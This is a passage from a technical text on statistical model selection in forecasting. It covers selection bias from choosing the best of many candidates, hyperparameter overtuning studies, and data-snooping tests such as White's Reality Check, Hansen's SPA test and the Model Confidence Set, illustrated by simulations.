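For example, suppose that the validation data are 100 yes-or-no outcomes, and that clerks recorded ten of them wrongly. A perfect forecaster has a measured error of 10%, because its forecasts differ from the ten wrong records. A candidate with a measured error of 5% must agree with at least five of the wrong records, so it is truly wrong in at least five of the 100 cases. A small pool seldom contains such a candidate, but a very large pool probably does, and that candidate will beat the perfect forecaster on measured error.

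Unequal noise can have the same effect even when the records are accurate. If a candidate drawn at random from the pool of one sound and 200 weak candidates scores 0.98, the chance that it is the sound one is about 12%. Below 0.98, that chance falls as the score improves. It is only 0.3% at 0.92, because the sound candidate's precise score almost never strays that far from 1.00, while one of the 200 noisy scores might.

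To decide how far up the ranking to go, Ng proposed an algorithm called LOOCVCV, which applies leave-one-out cross-validation to the act of choosing. It estimates how large a pool the forecaster could have searched before the search began to do harm. The steps are:

1. Train all K candidates and record their losses on each of the n validation cases. The candidates stay fixed from then on.
2. Set one validation case aside and rank the candidates by their average loss on the other n − 1.
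3. For each pool size j from 1 to K, imagine drawing j candidates at random and keeping the one with the best rank. Work out the expected loss of that candidate on the case set aside.
4. Repeat this for every validation case and average the results. This gives, for each j, an estimate of the true loss from choosing the best of j.
5. Find the j with the lowest estimate. From the full pool, choose the candidate at the percentile where the best of j candidates would typically fall.

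The third step needs no actual drawing. The candidate with rank r is the best of j random candidates with probability

$$\binom{K-r}{j-1}\Big/\binom{K}{j}$$

so one sorted list gives the answer for every j. In the last step, the best of j candidates has an average rank of (K + 1)/(j + 1) in the full pool. If K is 200 and the estimated loss is lowest at j = 20, the forecaster takes roughly the tenth-best score. If the estimated loss keeps falling all the way to j = K, the formula gives a rank of 1 and the forecaster takes the lowest score as usual.

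In experiments in one domain, Ng found that LOOCVCV consistently beat picking the lowest validation error, even with reasonably large validation sets. Schneider and colleagues point out that this advantage comes from noisy, synthetic data. With less noise, the method can be too cautious and do worse than simpler rules. LOOCVCV also needs a loss that is an average over separate cases, which rules out measures that depend on how a model ranks all the cases. And it assumes that the candidates are drawn independently from one distribution, which is true of random search but not of a search that proposes new settings near earlier winners.

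In forecasting, leaving out a single period removes little information if neighbouring periods have similar losses, so the estimates can be too favourable to large pools. A forecaster would have to leave out whole blocks of neighbouring periods, and a short validation period contains few such blocks.

The method also treats the candidates as interchangeable, so it cannot help much when only one of them is sound. Drawing half of the 201 candidates at random and keeping the best-scoring one would select the sound candidate about 10% of the time, compared with 9% for the full pool. The draw removes about half of the weak candidates, but half the time it also removes the sound one.

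### Cawley and Talbot's experiments

The idea that searching harder can give worse results is old in machine learning. Schneider and colleagues trace it to work such as a 1995 paper by Quinlan and Cameron-Jones, who found that more exhaustive searches for classification rules could produce worse rules and called this "oversearching". *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) later showed how much worse the results could be on ordinary datasets.

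Their main example was kernel ridge regression, which classifies a new case by its similarity to the training cases. The simple version has one hyperparameter that controls how quickly similarity fades with distance, while the flexible version has a separate one for each input. Both versions also have a hyperparameter that limits how closely the model fits the training data. Setting all the inputs' values equal turns the flexible version into the simple one, so the flexible version includes every simple setting, and its best setting can never be truly worse than the best simple one.

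Cawley and Talbot first used artificial data so they could compute the true error. They drew 1,000 samples of 64 points each and tuned the flexible version on every sample, step by step, to reduce its four-fold cross-validation error. On average, the true error fell for about 30 to 40 steps and then climbed slowly, while the cross-validation error kept falling. In some individual samples the climb was much steeper. The flexible version was capable of solving the problem. When they trained it on 4,096 points and tuned it on the true error, it misclassified 12.50% of cases, compared with about 12.38% for the best possible rule.

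They then compared the two versions on 13 public datasets, choosing the hyperparameters separately for each of up to 100 splits into training and test data. The validation score in the table is the sum of squared leave-one-out errors, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Dataset | Training cases | Inputs | Validation score, simple | Validation score, flexible | Test error, simple | Test error, flexible |
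|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 170 | 13 | 42.6 | 37.0 | 16.7% | 22.8% |
| Breast cancer | 200 | 9 | 70.6 | 66.8 | 26.7% | 28.8% |
| Waveform | 400 | 21 | 61.7 | 56.4 | 9.8% | 11.8% |
| German credit | 700 | 20 | 228.3 | 221.7 | 23.5% | 25.8% |
| Image | 1,300 | 18 | 74.1 | 44.5 | 3.0% | 2.2% |

On eight of the 13 datasets, the flexible version had the better average validation score and the worse average test error, although some of the differences were tiny. Its test error was significantly lower only on the image dataset, which had the most training cases.

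Luck in the validation score doesn't explain every loss. On two datasets, the flexible version had a slightly worse validation score than the simple one, which could not happen if the search had found the best flexible setting. Part of the loss on those two datasets may come from a search that got stuck. But that cannot explain the eight datasets where the search improved the validation score and test error still went up.

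Cawley and Talbot found the same problem when they repeated the comparison with Gaussian process classifiers, choosing the hyperparameters by Bayesian evidence (a measure of how probable the training data are under the model) instead of cross-validation. The flexible version had better evidence on all 13 datasets but a higher average test error on nine of them.

These are classification problems with independent cases, and the search covered a continuous range of settings, so there is no pool size K to compare with the earlier formulas. But because one set of settings contains the other, the experiments cleanly test the effect of having more to choose from, and they show that it clearly can hurt when data are scarce. Cawley and Talbot concluded that the effect is often as large as the differences between learning algorithms.

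### Forecasting studies with a fixed pool

Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares applied their pool of 50 models to 3,111 time series, most of them daily series from the M4 forecasting competition with at least 500 observations. They used each of ten scoring schemes to choose a model for one-step-ahead forecasts, then checked which of the 50 had the lowest root mean squared error on the test data.

The schemes found that best model only 7% to 10% of the time, compared with 2% for picking at random. Still, choosing the wrong model usually increased the error only slightly. The median selection loss was between 0.28% and 0.58% of the best model's error, and a single holdout was clearly worse than the other nine schemes.

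| Series | Number | Median loss, best scheme | Median loss, single holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,111 | 0.28% | 0.58% |
| Fewer than 1,000 observations | 371 | 1.19% | 2.25% |
| More than 1,000 observations | 2,740 | 0.24% | 0.51% |

Some losses were much larger than the medians. For short series scored with a single holdout, the gap between the lower and upper quartiles of the loss was 5.8 percentage points. Since the loss is never negative, at least a quarter of those series must have lost 5.8% or more.

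The study cannot show that a pool of 50 is safe for long series. The model that did best on the test data owes part of its lead to luck. If all 50 models were equally good and luck moved each one's test error independently with a standard deviation of only 0.125%, the best would appear 0.28% better than a typical choice, as much as the lowest median loss. The models can't all have been equal, or the schemes would have found the best one only 2% of the time. But some of the measured loss must be due to luck, and more of it for short series, whose test periods are also short.

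The small losses might also be due more to the pool than to the schemes. If 50 models make nearly the same forecasts one day ahead, choosing any one of them adds little error. Cerqueira and colleagues compare the schemes with random choice on how often they found the best model, but not on how much the error rose when they missed it. Without the second comparison, readers cannot tell how much of the low loss is due to good selection. The researchers caution that their loss figures depend strongly on the particular pool.

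Most importantly, the pool always had 50 models. To learn whether the last 40 helped or hurt, one would have to choose once from the first 10 and once from all 50 on the same series, then compare the chosen models' errors.

In their study of series-wise cross-validation, Cerqueira and colleagues used a smaller pool of ten neural-network designs and ran each of 11 collections of series with three random seeds. When some test series were new to the models, the seven scoring schemes picked the best design 15.2% to 36.4% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Selection loss averaged 0.016 to 0.044, or roughly 2% to 5% of the chosen designs' average errors of around 0.86. These are means, so they aren't comparable with the medians from the 50-model study.

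Schemes that found the best design more often did not always have a smaller selection loss. Repeated bootstrap sampling of the series found it least often, 15.2% of the time, but its loss of 0.019 equalled that of the scheme that found it most often. K-fold splitting across series had the largest loss, 0.044, and a single bad choice may account for much of it. On the quarterly tourism data, it chose a design with an error of 1.494, compared with 1.275 for the best choice by any scheme. A difference of that size on one collection adds 0.02 to an average over 11 collections. There were only 33 combinations of collection and seed, and each scheme found the best design in between 5 and 12 of them.

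The search was also larger than the nominal pool of ten suggests. For each design, the program first tried 20 random settings and kept the best, so each choice drew on about 200 configurations. Neither this study nor the 50-model study varied the size of the pool. Xue did, and found that choosing from 96 configurations instead of 16 slightly raised the error, but only after the behaviour of the series had changed.

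### How often a longer search ends up worse

Hyperparameter searches offer more direct evidence. A search that tries 500 configurations in sequence contains a pool of every size from 1 to 500, so anyone with the full record can see what would have happened if the search had stopped earlier.

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven published collections of search records, all of which included validation and test results. Most of the tasks were ordinary prediction on tabular data, not forecasting. Some searches tried settings at random. Others used fixed grids, which the team sampled at random to imitate a random search. The team measured relative overtuning, which is the share of the largest true improvement found during a search that had been lost by its end.

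About 60% of the searches analysed showed no overtuning, and about 70% lost less than a tenth of the improvement. But in about 10% overtuning was severe, with a relative value above 1, meaning the final choice was worse on test data than the first configuration tried. One collection showed almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the searches had some and over 15% had severe overtuning.

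These percentages leave out about 38.5% of all searches, in which the best test result along the way improved on the first configuration by less than 0.001, because dividing by so small an improvement would give meaningless values. The severe cases therefore make up about 6% of all searches, plus an unknown number among those left out. The exclusion removes some of the worst outcomes, because a search that abandoned a first configuration that was truly the best for something worse had no improvement to divide by. It also removes many harmless searches in which every configuration did about equally well, so it could have raised or lowered the 10%.

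A search that overtunes can still end with a better model than a shorter search would. In an example from Schneider and colleagues, one procedure tries a single configuration and has a test error of 0.35. Another tries ten and ends at 0.22, after passing through a configuration with an error of 0.20. Only the longer search overtunes, but its final choice is clearly better. To show that a longer search did harm, one has to compare its final choice with what the shorter search would have chosen. Relative overtuning above 1 means that the final choice has a higher test error than the first configuration tried, so a search that stopped after one configuration would have done better.

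They studied the effect of search length in the collection with the most systematic design, which contains 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each. The searches cover four learners, three performance measures, three dataset sizes and four ways of computing the validation score, on ten classification problems. They fitted a statistical model for the odds that a search has some overtuning after a given number of configurations. The fitted odds rise by about 70% between the 50th configuration and the 250th, but by only about 1% between the 250th and the 500th. When there is overtuning, its relative size grows by about 11% over the first interval and 4% over the second.

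The fitted curve turns down slightly after about 380 configurations, but this may be an artefact of the model, which uses a quadratic to describe the effect of length. A quadratic that rises and then flattens must eventually turn down.

The flattening makes sense for random search. Because the order is random, the kth configuration takes the lead with probability 1/k, as with equally good candidates. A search therefore has about six leaders in its first 250 configurations and, on average, fewer than one new leader in the next 250. Overtuning can't change unless the leader does. This protection depends on the random order, so it wouldn't apply to a forecaster who starts with proven methods and then adds weaker ones, as in the table of weak candidates.

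The learner and the amount of data affected overtuning more than the later part of the search did. The odds of it were about five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible boosted-tree learner, as for the elastic net, and about half as high with 5,000 observations as with 500. That fits Cawley and Talbot's results, where the problem was worst for flexible models on small datasets.

### Earlier findings on search length

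According to Schneider and colleagues, Fabris and Freitas (2019) ran Auto-sklearn, a program that automatically chooses learners and their settings, on 17 datasets and found no significant correlation between the number of configurations tried and the gap between validation and test scores. Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn (2025) did find such a correlation on 64 datasets, in searches by Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier scores to decide what to try next.

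These results conflict less than they seem to, because a non-significant correlation across only seventeen datasets is weak evidence that search length has no effect. The effect grows as slowly as $m_K$, so it is hard to detect with so few datasets. Going from 100 independent candidates to 1,000 raises the expected optimism by less than a third, and by even less if the search concentrates on similar settings. The datasets also differ in size and noise, which affect the gap much more than search length does.

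Both teams also measured optimism, the gap between the winner's two scores, but a larger gap doesn't necessarily mean a worse model. In 2021, Makarova and colleagues measured test performance itself while tuning three learners on 19 datasets. With the elastic net, test performance often declined late in the search even as the validation score kept improving. Schröder and colleagues found that Bayesian optimization produced a larger gap between validation and test scores than random search did, but chose models that performed slightly better on the test data.

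## Testing whether the winner beats a simple reference forecast

The best model in a pool can still forecast no better than the last observed value carried forward. Anyone who wants to rely on it has to compare it with a reference forecast, and the comparison has to account for the model having been selected as the best of many. Otherwise, when the pool is large, the winner will often appear to beat the reference even if no candidate truly does.

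### Why the usual test fails for a winner

Write $d_{k,t}$ for the reference forecast's loss in period t minus candidate k's loss, so that a positive value favours the candidate, and $\bar d_k$ for its average over n periods. The usual test of whether two forecasts are equally accurate, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, divides this average by its standard error:

$$DM_k = \frac{\bar d_k}{\mathrm{se}(\bar d_k)}$$

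The standard error must allow for autocorrelation, which usually extends to h − 1 periods for overlapping forecasts h steps ahead. In a long sample, a candidate exactly as accurate as the reference should produce a test statistic above 1.645 only 5% of the time.

That 5% applies to a candidate chosen before anyone saw the data. Testing the winner means checking whether any of the K candidates has a test statistic above 1.645. With 50 candidates that are all as accurate as the reference, at least one will exceed that threshold 92% of the time if the statistics are independent. They seldom are, because every loss difference includes the same reference loss. If the losses of the candidates and the reference are independent and equally variable, the differences have a correlation of 0.5 and the rate falls to 47%, still about nine times the intended 5%.

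The simplest remedy is to choose the winner on one stretch of data and test it on a later one. The ordinary test is then valid because the forecaster tests a single candidate fixed in advance, but this leaves less data for choosing. The alternative is to test the winner on the same data used to choose it, and to compare its lead over the reference forecast with the lead that the best of K useless candidates would have by luck.

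### White's Reality Check

White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, showed how to make that comparison by resampling. The hypothesis under test is that no candidate has a lower expected loss than the reference:

$$\max_k E[d_{k,t}] \le 0$$

The steps are:

1. Compute the loss difference $d_{k,t}$ for every candidate in every period.
2. Average the differences for each candidate and take the largest average. The test statistic is $T = \sqrt{n}\,\max_k \bar d_k$.
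3. Build an artificial validation period. Start at a random date and copy that period's differences for all candidates. Then either move to the next date or, with a small probability q, jump to a new random one, and continue until there are n periods. The blocks have an average length of 1/q, or ten periods if q is 0.1.
4. Average each candidate's differences over the artificial period, giving $\bar d_k^*$, and subtract its original average. The largest result gives $T^* = \sqrt{n}\,\max_k(\bar d_k^* - \bar d_k)$.
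5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 perhaps 500 or 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of the $T^*$ values that exceed T.

Subtracting the original averages removes any real advantage or disadvantage, so the artificial data represent a pool in which every candidate performs exactly as well as the reference on average. The candidates keep their original forecasts and are not retrained. Skipping retraining is valid if the models minimise the same loss in training as in the comparison, or if the validation period is short relative to the training data.

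As in the bootstrap estimate of optimism, the blocks preserve most of the autocorrelation, and using the same dates for every candidate allows for similarity without an effective number. Near-copies do well or badly together, so the best of them is hardly better than any one alone. Unrelated candidates are lucky in different resamples, which makes the maximum larger. Suppose that the winner of 50 candidates leads the reference by 2 standard errors, and that all the differences are equally variable:

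| Correlation between the candidates' differences | Approximate p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 (exact copies) | 2% |
| 0.95 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 30% |
| 0 | 68% |

White applied the test to daily returns of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The pool contained 3,654 linear models, one for each combination of three from 29 indicators that traders compute from past prices. The reference forecast was the average past return, and the comparison covered 758 trading days from 1991 to 1994.

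| Measure | Reference | Best of 3,654 | p-value ignoring the search | Reality Check p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error | 0.00641 | 0.00637 | 0.107 | 0.367 |
| Direction forecast correctly | 50.8% | 54.7% | 0.0036 | 0.204 |

Someone who reported only the best model for direction would have claimed very strong evidence, when a lead that large arises by luck in about a fifth of such searches. (White's proofs do not fully cover the measure of direction, and White relied on simulations to justify using it.)

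Many of these models shared indicators, so the search raised the p-values far less than 3,654 independent candidates would have. For squared error, the increase was about what four independent candidates would cause. For direction, it was what roughly 60 would cause, although this figure is uncertain because the smaller p-value is based on only about two of 500 resamples. The same pool can evidently have quite different effective numbers of candidates for different measures, and the bootstrap doesn't require choosing a number.

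The procedure also works when candidates are added over time. To add one, the forecaster needs only the current T, the list of $T^*$ values and the resampled dates, not the earlier candidates' losses. A colleague could therefore continue the search without knowing which models had already been tried, provided that both use the same data, reference forecast and resampled dates. In White's runs, the p-value dropped whenever a new candidate took the lead and rose slowly as others were added without beating it.

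### How poor candidates hide a good one

The Reality Check treats every candidate as if it tied with the reference, even those that are obviously worse. It also compares raw average differences, so the candidates with the most variable losses have the most influence on the maximum. For both reasons, including a bad model can raise the p-value of a good one.

In 2005 the econometrician Peter Hansen proposed a *test of superior predictive ability* that makes two changes. First, it divides each average difference by its standard error, so that a noisy lead counts for less. Second, it no longer treats clearly poor candidates as if they tied with the reference. If a candidate trails by more than √(2 ln ln n) standard errors, which is about 1.75 for n = 100 periods, the test leaves its resampled averages centred on its actual, negative result, so it rarely produces the maximum. If no candidate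 has a lower average loss than the reference, the statistic is zero.

Suppose that one candidate beats the reference by an average of 0.3 over 100 periods, with a standard error of 0.1. The forecaster then pads the pool with 50 bad models, each of which trails the reference by 2.0 with a standard error of 0.5. Treating the differences as normal and independent gives:

| Test | p-value for the good candidate alone | p-value after adding 50 bad models |
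|---|---|---|
| Reality Check | 0.1% | almost 100% |
| Standardised, but with every candidate centred on a tie | 0.1% | 7% |
| Superior predictive ability | 0.1% | 0.1% |

None of the bad models looks useful, but the Reality Check removes their average deficit of 2.0. Each still has a standard error of 0.5, so the luckiest of the 50 almost always gains more than 0.3. Standardising removes most of the resulting increase in the p-value. The rest comes from counting 51 contenders when there is only one, and setting the bad models aside removes that too.

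Padding the pool with weak models cannot cause a false positive in the Reality Check, because a new candidate that doesn't take the lead can only raise the p-value. But a forecaster with a large, carelessly chosen pool may miss a model that does beat the reference forecast and wrongly conclude that none does.

### Which candidates beat the reference

A significant result from either test means that at least one candidate, probably the winner, beats the reference. A forecaster who wants to combine several models or keep a backup also needs to know which other candidates beat the reference.

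Romano and Wolf (2005), in *Stepwise Multiple Testing as Formalized Data Snooping*, identify which candidates beat the reference forecast by repeating the comparison. They start with the whole pool, use the bootstrap to find how large the best standardised lead would be by luck, and accept every candidate whose lead exceeds this threshold. Then they remove the accepted candidates and compute a new threshold from those that remain. With fewer candidates left, the threshold is usually lower, so others may pass. The procedure stops when a round accepts no candidates.

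For example, suppose that the top four of ten independent candidates lead the reference by 3.4, 2.60, 2.54 and 1.9 standard errors. At the 5% level, the threshold for ten candidates is 2.57, so two pass in the first round. The threshold for the remaining eight is 2.49, so the candidate at 2.54, which a single round would have missed, passes in the second. The threshold for the remaining seven is 2.44, and none of them passes.

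The procedure controls the *familywise error rate*, which *The Romano-Wolf Multiple Hypothesis Correction in Stata* defines as the probability of rejecting at least one true null hypothesis in a family. Here, that is the chance that the list includes any candidate no better than the reference, and the procedure keeps it near 5% in large samples. Older corrections, such as Bonferroni's and Holm's, also control this rate but ignore the correlation between candidates, so they usually find fewer of the candidates that do beat the reference.

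### Which candidates might be the best

When the last observed value is easy to beat, the forecaster would rather know which candidates could be the best in the pool. *The Model Confidence Set* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) proposed a method that needs no reference forecast. It tests whether all the candidates have the same expected loss. If the test rejects, the method removes the worst performer and repeats the test on the rest until it no longer rejects. The remaining candidates form the *model confidence set*.

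At the 5% level, the set contains all the truly best candidates with at least 95% probability in large samples, much as a confidence interval contains an unknown number. Errors don't accumulate over the repeated tests. The method can lose one of the best candidates only by wrongly rejecting equality among the best ones or by removing one of them while worse candidates remain. The second mistake becomes rare as the data grow, and the method stops at the first test that does not reject.

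Hansen and colleagues used the model confidence set to settle a disagreement about forecasting inflation. One team of economists had reported that its models beat a forecast of no change, while another had found such a forecast hard to beat. The two teams had used different versions of that forecast. The first carried forward the last month's inflation rate, which was never in the confidence set. The second used the rate over the past year, which had the lowest squared error of all in the later, calmer period. Correcting for the size of the pool does not make up for a weak reference like the first team's.

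Aparicio and López de Prado (2018), in *How hard is it to pick the right model?*, object that the method needs a very high signal-to-noise ratio to be useful. They simulated 50 or 100 independent trading strategies over 250 days, with one truly superior strategy among them. The method eliminated all the others only when the superior strategy's annual Sharpe ratio was above 7. They put the S&P 500's ratio at 0.38 for 1996 to 2014 and say that even the best hedge funds typically have ratios below 2.

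Hansen and colleagues had already replied to this kind of objection in their original paper. They argue that the set ought to be large when the data contain too little information to separate good models from bad, and they call this a strength. One year of returns contains very little information, giving each Sharpe ratio a standard error of about 1, and a sole survivor has to be clearly ahead of every rival, including the luckiest. Beating a fixed reference of zero is easier, and in a pool of 50 a measured ratio of about 3.1 would be enough at the 5% level. The figure of 7 is therefore high in large part because the winner has to beat every rival. It would be lower for correlated strategies, as Aparicio and López de Prado acknowledge.

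The reply does not address another of their results, in which the method discarded a large share of equally good strategies when given only 12 quarterly Sharpe ratios for each. The method's guarantee holds for long samples, and 12 observations are too few for resampling in blocks. With a short validation period, a forecaster can trust a large confidence set, which shows that the data are uninformative, more than a small one, which may have dropped models as good as those it kept.

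### When every candidate contains the reference

All these tests require the loss differences to vary even when the candidates are no better than the reference. This condition can fail when the reference is a special case of every candidate, which econometricians call *nesting*. For example, a regression of next month's value on this month's value and five predictors becomes a random walk if the coefficient on this month's value is 1 and the others are 0.

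If the extra predictors are useless, the candidate with its ideal coefficients makes the same forecasts as the reference, so the true loss difference is zero in every period. The measured difference comes entirely from errors in estimating coefficients that should have been zero. These errors slightly favor the reference on average, so the test statistic no longer follows a normal distribution. Tests that assume a normal distribution will usually reject too rarely.

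In *Reality Checks and Comparisons of Nested Predictive Models*, Clark and McCracken (2010) used simulated series to compare a simple reference model with up to 127 larger models that contained it, testing at the 10% level. When no predictor helped, White's bootstrap with a standardised statistic rejected the null hypothesis at most 1.2% of the time. The test also often missed useful predictors. When one of seven predictors helped, and the models had 80 starting observations and 80 one-step forecasts, it rejected only 6.0% of the time, compared with 12.9% for Hansen's test.

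Their own bootstrap raised the rate for the same standardised statistic to 43.3%. It works as follows:

1. Fit the model with all the predictors to the whole series and keep its residuals.
2. Multiply each residual by a random draw from a standard normal distribution. (For forecasts several steps ahead, a further step preserves the correlation between overlapping errors.)
3. Add the results to the reference model's fitted values. This gives an artificial series in which the extra predictors are useless.
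4. Refit every model to the artificial series as it moves forward in time, and record the largest test statistic.
5. Repeat many times, and reject at the 10% level if the real statistic exceeds 90% of the artificial ones.

With useless predictors and one-step forecasts, this procedure rejected between 9.1% and 12.3% of the time in two of the three simulated designs, close to the intended 10%. It rejected 14.0% to 16.7% of the time in the third, which imitated stock returns and their very persistent predictors. Hansen's test could also reject too often. In the stock-return design, with only 40 forecasts made four steps ahead, it rejected 34.8% of the time although nothing could beat the reference. Clark and McCracken suspect the cause was the standard error estimate, which is unreliable in short samples with overlapping errors.

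Their method requires linear models fitted by least squares, and it refits all of them for every artificial series, which would take a lot of computation for a large pool of neural networks. It also tests a different hypothesis from the one many forecasters have in mind. A rejection means the extra predictors contain some information, but the larger model may still forecast worse than the reference because it must estimate its coefficients from limited data.

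The same distinction applies to a simpler test for a single nested comparison, which Clark and Kenneth West published in 2007. It gives the larger model credit for the noise in its estimates. With $\hat y_{0,t}$ and $\hat y_{k,t}$ for the two forecasts, it replaces the difference in squared errors by

$$(y_t-\hat y_{0,t})^2 - \left[(y_t-\hat y_{k,t})^2 - (\hat y_{0,t}-\hat y_{k,t})^2\right]$$

and tests whether the average is above zero. A model can therefore pass while having a higher squared error than the reference.

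In practice, a forecaster may not know whether the models are effectively nested. Two models with different predictors also make the same ideal forecasts if only their shared predictors matter. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, handle this by adding a little artificial noise to the test statistic:

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\bar d + \eta\,\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_t e_t}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2 + \eta^2\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_t e_t^2}}$$

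Here the $e_t$ are independent standard normal draws, $\hat\sigma^2$ is the estimated variance of $\sqrt{n}\,\bar d$, and η shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. The noise has little effect when the forecasts differ, because the variation in their difference is much larger. If that difference shrinks to zero, the noise dominates, and the ratio is still approximately normal.

For a whole pool, they add separate noise to each comparison and find the critical values with a block bootstrap. In their simulations, this version controlled false rejections better than Hansen's test and had similar power. Their rule for choosing η requires derivatives of each model's loss with respect to its parameters, which a random forest does not have.

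### The 4Cast Lab simulation

Gogas (2026), in *4Cast Lab*, compared several of these tests with common ways of reporting forecasting results. 4Cast Lab is a free forecasting program that Gogas develops. The study ran the program on 400 artificial monthly series of 300 observations each, 100 from each of four designs, so that the correct answers were known.

In two designs the target was a random walk, so no model could beat using the last value as the forecast. The predictors were either persistent series unrelated to the target or random walks themselves. In the other two designs, one predictor explained 5% or 30% of the variance of the next monthly change. The program trained ten models on the first 80% of each series, chose one by cross-validation within that period, and kept the last 60 months as test data.

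The table shows how often each rule declared a success. In the two random-walk columns, every success is false.

| Rule for declaring success | Random walk, unrelated predictors | Random walk, random-walk predictors | Weak signal (5%) | Strong signal (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen model has an R² of at least 0.5 on the test data | 92% | 95% | 100% | 99% |
| Best of ten on the test data beats the last value | 32% | 32% | 49% | 87% |
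| Model chosen by cross-validation beats the last value, no test | 25% | 21% | 41% | 81% |
| Same model, Diebold–Mariano p < 0.05 | 0% | 1% | 5% | 36% |
| Same, with Holm's correction for comparisons with other models | 0% | 1% | 3% | 31% |
| Same model, Clark–West p < 0.05 | 7% | 13% | 23% | 85% |
| Reality Check over all ten, p < 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Superior predictive ability over all ten, p < 0.05 | 1% | 5% | 9% | 43% |

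R², the share of the target's variance that a model accounts for, is not evidence of skill here. A random walk drifts so far that any forecast near its last value accounts for most of the variance. The median R² was 0.84 even when nothing was predictable.

Choosing the winner on the test data raised false successes from 21–25% to 32%, a modest increase for a pool of ten. A candidate exactly as good as the last-value forecast would beat it about half the time, and the best of ten such candidates would beat it even more often. The low rates suggest that most candidates were truly worse than the last-value forecast, as expected of models that estimate unnecessary coefficients. A pool of candidates closer to it in accuracy would probably produce more false successes under the same rule.

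The Diebold–Mariano test rejected less often than its nominal 5%, which Gogas attributes to nesting. The Clark–West test found many more of the real signals but gave too many false successes when the predictors were random walks, so the program reports it only as supporting evidence. The Reality Check did not reject in any of the 400 series, even when the signal was strong. Gogas points to its known loss of power when the pool contains poor models. Among the rules that kept false successes at 5% or below, the test of superior predictive ability detected the most real signals, but only slightly more than the Diebold–Mariano test. With 100 series per design, each rate has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points.

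The tests have low power partly because the test period is short. A rough calculation, treating the months as independent and normal, suggests that even a forecaster who knew the true relationship would pass the Diebold–Mariano test only about 14% of the time with the weak signal and 63% with the strong one. Passing 80% of the time with the weak signal would take about 600 months, or 50 years, of test data. Most of these failures are therefore better described as inconclusive than as evidence that the winner is no better than the last value.

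The simulation also exposed a mistake in the program. When no model beats the reference on the test data, the statistic for superior predictive ability is zero and the p-value should be 1. The program counted only resampled statistics strictly greater than the observed one. Most resampled statistics were also zero in these cases, so the program reported a p-value close to 0 and a significant result. This made the test falsely reject the null hypothesis in 22% and 32% of the series in the two random-walk designs.

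Gogas had earlier checked the program's p-values against other software, but only in cases where some model beat the reference forecast. The table shows the corrected results. Anyone who writes their own version of such a test should run it on unpredictable series before trusting its results.

### Results on real series

Gogas then drew 60 monthly series at random from the M4 forecasting competition and dropped one because the program could not produce a reference forecast for it. The models forecast the level of each series from its last 12 values. The reference forecast was the last value or the training average, whichever did better on the training data. The median test period was 62 months.

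| Share of 59 series | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of ten on the test data beats the reference | 78% | 83% | 85% | 68% |
| Model chosen by cross-validation beats the reference | 69% | 69% | 61% | 36% |
| Same, Diebold–Mariano p < 0.05 | 44% | 47% | 39% | 8% |
| Superior predictive ability over all ten, p < 0.05 | 47% | 56% | 51% | 29% |
| Reality Check over all ten, p < 0.05 | 20% | 17% | 14% | 3% |
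| Chosen model significantly worse than the reference | 5% | 7% | 8% | 17% |

Nobody knows which successes on these series are real. But at every horizon, between a fifth and just over a quarter of the chosen models beat the reference by an amount that the test could not distinguish from luck. Someone comparing only the errors would have counted these models as successes.

At 12 months, the test over the whole pool was significant on 29% of the series, but the chosen model was significantly better than the reference on only 8%. A significant result for the pool doesn't show that the chosen model beats the reference, because cross-validation may well have picked a different model from the one that does. The 90% confidence sets kept an average of about four of the ten models at each horizon.

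Changing what the models predicted improved accuracy more than any test could. When they predicted the level, the chosen model's average scaled error at 12 months was 2.21, compared with 1.37 for repeating the last value, because values fell outside the flexible learners' training range. When they predicted the change from the current value, the chosen model's error fell to 1.31.

Gogas also used the American unemployment rate, training on data up to early 2010 and testing on 2010 to 2025, which included the rise from 4.4% to 14.8% in April 2020. Cross-validation selected linear models, which did 9% to 35% worse than repeating the last value. Gradient boosting beat the last value by 19% at 12 months, but the test of superior predictive ability gave a p-value of 0.12, and all ten models stayed in the confidence set. Someone choosing on the test data would probably have reported gradient boosting's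 advantage as a discovery. Gogas considers it a reasonable hypothesis to check on new data.

These tests correct only for the candidates the forecaster includes. They don't correct for trying several targets, datasets or settings in separate runs and reporting the run that worked. Data preparation can also involve a search that the tests leave out. In another of Gogas's checks, the data had 80 rows and 120 predictors of pure noise. Choosing the predictors once on all the training rows, before cross-validation, gave a model an apparent score of 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing. Repeating the choice inside each fold gave 0.42. A Reality Check that used the inflated validation scores could not have corrected for the search through the 120 predictors, because its inputs would not have included that search.

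## Estimating the winner's true error

A shop that sets its stock levels by a forecast needs to know how large the errors will be, not only that the model beats repeating the last observed value. The winner's validation error underestimates its future errors. The forecaster can either score the winner on data that played no part in the choice, or estimate the bias and add it to the validation error.

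### An untouched final period

The simplest method is to set aside the last stretch of the series, choose the winner using only the earlier data, and score that one model once on the held-out stretch. Because the winner is fixed before it is scored, its average loss there has an expected value of $L_w$, however many candidates it was chosen from. This holds as long as the series keeps behaving as it did in that final stretch.

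Holding back data to test the winner leaves less for choosing it. In the running example, 50 equally good candidates compete over 100 periods. If the forecaster holds back the last 20, the winner's score on them has a standard error of 1.41/√20, or 0.32. The uncorrected winning score from all 100 periods was too low by 0.32 on average, so the holdout estimate is typically off by about as much, although it is unbiased. Holding back 50 periods lowers the standard error to 0.20 but leaves only half the data for choosing.

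Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, give several reasons to distrust holdout tests in finance. They cite a rule of thumb against using one with fewer than 1,000 observations, which is about 20 years of weekly trading. Holding back the end of the series also removes the most recent data, which is often the best guide to the future. Researchers also usually know how markets behaved in the final period, and this can influence which candidates they design, even if they have never run a program on that data.

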